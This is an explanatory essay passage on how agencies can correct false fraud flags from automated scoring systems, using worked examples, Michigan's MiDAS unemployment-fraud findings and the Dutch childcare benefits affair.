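After a reviewer overturns a flag, the false record behind it may remain in several databases, and the same fault may have produced other flags that nobody has questioned. The agency has to fix both problems, because the flagged person can't see most of those databases and doesn't know whose records contain the same error.

### Correcting one flag

For the invented benefit claimant, whose file contains another person's tax record, a full correction takes five steps.

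1. Fix the source. If a caseworker only deletes the income mismatch from her case file, the false link between her and the other person's tax record survives in the matching database. The agency has to break that link and attach the right record.
2. Cancel the flag and its consequences. The agency restarts her payments, pays what she missed, refunds any penalty and reconsiders later decisions that relied on the flag.
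3. Tell every organisation that received the flag. In the EU, Article 19 of the GDPR requires this for corrected data, unless it is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.
4. Stop the error from returning. Software that matches by name will make the same link at the next data refresh, so the agency needs a stored instruction never to join these two records. Someone should also check her file after the refresh.
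5. Correct the training data. If a caseworker recorded her as a fraudster, the next version of a machine-learning model would learn from that false label.

The agency should still keep a restricted copy of the original file and score, marked as wrong. Without it, nobody could reproduce the flag or later show the flagged person that the mistake had happened.

The third step depends on a list of recipients, which many agencies may not have. Gilman reports that people accused by Michigan's unemployment agency struggled to find work because the fraud finding appeared on background checks. An agency can quickly cancel its own flag without knowing which employers have seen it.

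### How a false label leads to more flags

Suppose the claimant's agency adds a fourth input to its formula, worth 30 points, for anyone with an earlier fraud flag. A year later the wrong tax record is gone, but nobody has cleared the old flag. She has moved again and missed another appointment, so she scores 5 + 10 + 10 + 30 = 55, above the threshold of 50. Without the old flag she would score 25 and would not be flagged again, but a caseworker who sees both flags may think the second confirms the first.

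False labels can also raise the scores of people whose own files are correct. Suppose a model learns from 200 past cases that have both an address change and an income mismatch, and staff labelled 40 of them as fraud. The model will estimate a risk of about 20% for anyone with those two inputs. Now suppose 30 of those 40 people were honest but had a stranger's tax record on file. With their cases removed, 10 of the remaining 170 are fraudulent, or about 6%. An agency with a threshold of 10% would have flagged everyone with those two inputs because of mistakes in 30 files.

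Correcting the labels doesn't change a model that is already in use, so the agency also has to retrain it. Retraining would be excessive for one label among thousands, but not for 30 labels that double or triple a group's estimated risk.

### Searching for the same fault

To find other people with the claimant's problem, an investigator describes the fault as a condition that a database can test. Here, the condition could be that the software attached a tax record by name alone and the date of birth on that record differs from the claimant's. The investigator searches past decisions for this condition, using the records as they stood at the time, because a later correction may have hidden the fault. The investigator then attaches the right record to each file and replays the decision. The agency reopens the cases in which the result changes.

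Suppose the search finds 400 files, and staff confirm that each contains a stranger's tax record. Of these people, the agency had flagged 130.

| Original result | Result with the right record | Files | What the agency should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | No flag | 90 | Reopen the case and suspend the consequences |
| Flag | Flag | 40 | Correct the record and check any decision that cited the wrong income |
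| No flag | No flag | 262 | Correct the record |
| No flag | Flag | 8 | Treat as a new referral, with no penalty before a review |

The 40 flags remain because those people's own tax records also differ from their declared income. In the last row, the stranger's income happened to match what the person had declared, which hid a real mismatch.

Ignoring the 262 people whom the error has not yet harmed would be a mistake. One of them might have a score of 25 from a false income mismatch alone. If she moves house, her score will rise to 65 and the system will flag her.

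Any penalty based only on one of the 90 flags that disappear is no longer justified. Losing the flag doesn't prove that all 90 people are honest, just as the corrected score doesn't prove that the claimant is. An investigation may even have found separate evidence against some of them.

The result also depends on how the investigator defines the search condition. A search for matched records with different dates of birth misses strangers who share both a name and a date of birth, and it wrongly includes correct matches where someone mistyped the date. The agency can estimate how many errors it missed by checking a random sample of the files outside the condition. If it checks 200 and finds no wrong records, up to about 1.5% of the remaining files could still plausibly have one, which would be as many as 75 people if 5,000 files remain.

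### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan had to carry out a much larger search to undo the findings that MiDAS, its unemployment-fraud system, made between October 2013 and August 2015. Gilman's account of how the system made a finding relies partly on court opinions that repeat the claimants' allegations. According to Gilman, MiDAS, like Robodebt, averaged people's earnings, in this case over each quarter, and treated a mismatch with their weekly reports as possible fraud.

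The system then posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for an answer. It was examining claims up to six years old, so many claimants no longer used their accounts, and the agency didn't write, email or phone to tell them about the questions. If a claimant didn't reply or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded fraud. The agency then demanded up to four times the original benefits, plus interest, and collected the money from wages and tax refunds. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but most learned of the finding after the deadline.

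In 2016 the state re-examined 22,427 of these cases and concluded that 20,965 were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The 93% error rate mentioned earlier comes from this review. The state then reviewed the rest, and Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for cases that nobody had appealed.

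| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

The investigators may have stopped some false findings, or the computer may have sent them stronger cases. Either way, many errors remained after human review.

A claimant whose fraud finding was reversed may still have owed money. The agency said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Their fraud labels and penalties were wrong, but a review that checked only whether claimants had been overpaid would have upheld many of them.

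*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim report by Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency, counts 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. Of these, 72% involved the same fault, averaged quarterly wages, so a single database condition could have found almost 5,000 of them. The agency reversed these decisions unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers often didn't do, so some of these people may have worked while claiming. This seems the right way to treat missing evidence, since the agency had made the accusation. In another 7.5% of reversals, the relevant information had reached the agency after its decision and had remained in the file since then.

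The agency began refunding more than $20.8 million. In February 2017, the agency settled a federal lawsuit by agreeing to keep the changes it had made since ending automatic findings (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). A class action for damages, *Bauserman*, ended in a $20 million settlement that a court approved in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings had stopped (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024).

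The claimants' lawyers say in Pitt Law PC's *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval* that just over 3,000 people share the $20 million settlement. The state's review had covered 49,910 people, but a 2019 state Supreme Court decision reduced the number who qualified for the settlement, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022). The lawyers told Bridge Michigan that class members would get back more than they had lost (*Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*). Other people received refunds through the review or may benefit from a separate $55 million settlement, which Gilman lists as awaiting approval in April 2025.

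### Why appeal results are a poor measure of errors

A system can make many errors even when few of its decisions are overturned on appeal, a figure agencies sometimes cite in its defense. In Michigan, appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases, about 7% of the total. Even if every appeal had succeeded, an official could have said that 93% of the findings stood, but the review later reversed about 70% of the findings that nobody had appealed.

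The success rate of appeals is also a poor estimate of the share of flags that are wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those flagged. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 flags, of which 300 are wrong, and a tribunal decides every appeal correctly.

| Who appeals | Appeals against wrong flags | Appeals against correct flags | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of people with wrong flags, 5% of the others | 60 | 35 | 63% |
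| 2% of people with wrong flags, 5% of the others | 6 | 35 | 15% |

The true error rate is 30% in both rows. One would expect the first row if honest people are more likely to contest a flag. The second could occur if the agency sends letters to old addresses and honest people, who have no reason to expect trouble, never check for them.

In general, if a share $e$ of flags is wrong, and people appeal wrong flags at a rate $a_w$ and correct flags at a rate $a_c$, the success rate is

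$$\frac{e\,a_w}{e\,a_w + (1-e)\,a_c}$$

This equals $e$ only if the two groups appeal at the same rate (except when every flag is wrong or none is). A real tribunal also makes mistakes, and it may see evidence the agency never had.

Michigan's own figures differ. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found appeals upheld fraud in only 8% of cases, which would suggest an error rate above the review's 70%. The agency reported that judges had reversed or modified 41% of its decisions in the year to September 2016, but that figure covers all kinds of decisions, not just fraud.

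Re-examining a random sample avoids this problem, as long as the agency draws it from all flags, including closed cases and people who never replied. If reviewers check 200 flags and find 60 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 24% and 37%. Reviewers can still make mistakes, and a sample of flags can't be used to measure fraud the system missed.

A large sample doesn't correct for bias in how the cases were selected. In Michigan, the computer alone had decided 40,195 cases. The state's first review covered more than half that number and had a reversal rate of 93%, well above the final 85%. If the final figure includes that first batch, the rate for the remaining computer-only cases was about 74%. A random sample of 400 cases would probably have come within four percentage points of 85%, with a small fraction of the work.

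### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Officials and recovery rules caused much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, so fixing a faulty model would not have been enough to undo it. From 2013, the tax authority used an automated system to look for fraud by parents receiving these benefits. Gilman reports that its algorithm associated low income and ethnic-minority background with higher risk, and that it processed data on dual nationality. The authority wrongly pursued as many as 30,000 parents, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

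The model helped to choose whom to suspect, but it didn't require staff to treat those parents as they did. In a July 2026 letter, Ministerie van Financiën (2026), the Dutch finance ministry, lists five signs that officials treated a parent with bias:

- they stopped the benefit without assessing the individual case;
- they demanded too wide a range of documents;
- they carried out a "zero tolerance" investigation;
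- they noticed that information was missing and didn't ask for it; or
- they refused or reduced the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

None of these depends on the risk score. An investigator who replayed the model could learn which parents it had selected and whether nationality had raised their scores, but not whether an official had read their letters.

Recovering the money then made the harm worse. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* describes a mother from whom the authority reclaimed or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, part of it correctly. The authority also deducted the debts from her housing and healthcare benefits. From 2017 to 2022 it seized part of her wages, which left her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled that the state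 must also compensate her three children, although it called the family's case exceptional.

Reconstructing what happened to each family has proved very difficult. Officials had stopped many payments because a parent had supposedly failed to reply to a letter. Years later, the benefits office could not always show that anyone had sent the letter, and it could count this lack of proof against the government when deciding whether a parent was a victim. The ministry has postal records, but it argues in its July letter that they show only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded.

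This has led to a dispute about parents who may have been wrongly recognised as victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents and paid each of them €30,000 or more. NRC relied on seven people involved in the assessments and on internal emails and memos. If the number is right, the payments total at least €600 million. The responsible minister, Sandra Palmen, called the report incorrect and incomplete. She also said that the only way to find out would be to repeat every assessment, including the parent's own account, and that she would not do this. Nobody has therefore shown how many payments were wrong. Reassessing a random sample of a few hundred cases would cost much less than repeating them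 all, but it would still reopen cases that the government had promised those parents were closed.

The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the recovery operation over several years, according to answers it gave to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house of parliament. About 60% of recognised victims received the minimum of €30,000. Parents with greater losses can claim additional damages. The ministry had received just over 20,000 such claims by June 2026 and expected about 26,000.

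The government aims to settle all the claims by the end of 2027. But SGH, the foundation that most parents choose to handle their claims, completes about 300 a month and would need to complete 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. At 300 a month, the 7,250 claims it had in July would take two years. By October, the government was expected to miss its target, according to Nieuws.nl's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel*.

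### Waiting for appeals or reopening every case

An agency that discovers a shared fault can wait for people to appeal or reopen every affected case itself. The usual argument for waiting is that someone has to examine each reopened file, and many of the people concerned may not care about an old flag that had few consequences. The search and replay reduce the number of files that need review. In the example of 400 files, reviewing all of them for two hours each would take 800 hours, while reviewing the 90 whose results changed would take 180. If people appealed at Michigan's rate of 7%, only about six of the 90 would get their flags removed, and the agency would have to establish the same fault again for each appeal.

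Finality is a more serious objection. Agencies need to close their accounts, evidence disappears, and people need to know that a decision in their favour will last. Time limits help with all three, but they work badly when the person couldn't have known about the error. In Michigan, lawyers were unsure whether people whose money the state had seized before 9 September 2012 could recover it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. The Dutch government uses finality to protect parents from having to repay compensation. It is reasonable to treat these situations differently, because a parent may have spent the compensation in good faith, while a state that keeps money it took by mistake has no comparable interest to protect.

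Automatic reopening is mostly fairer than relying on appeals, which work best for people who open their post, understand the decision and have time to fight it. Gilman argues that individual hearings can't deal with errors on the scale that automated systems produce. However, a generous scheme can also be unfair. NRC's sources said that recognising too many parents as victims had delayed help for the real ones.

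Automatic reopening also works better for cancelling flags than for measuring losses. A database can show that 90 people should get their money back, but not which of them lost a home as a result. The Dutch scheme had to choose between fixed sums and individual assessment, and its older damages committee would have needed another ten to twenty years to finish. Payouts through SGH averaged €72,937, compared with about €26,000 through the committee, according to figures discussed in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. The government attributes the gap partly to differences in who used each route and in how each judged whether the affair had caused a loss. Two families with the same losses could therefore receive different amounts depending on which route they chose.
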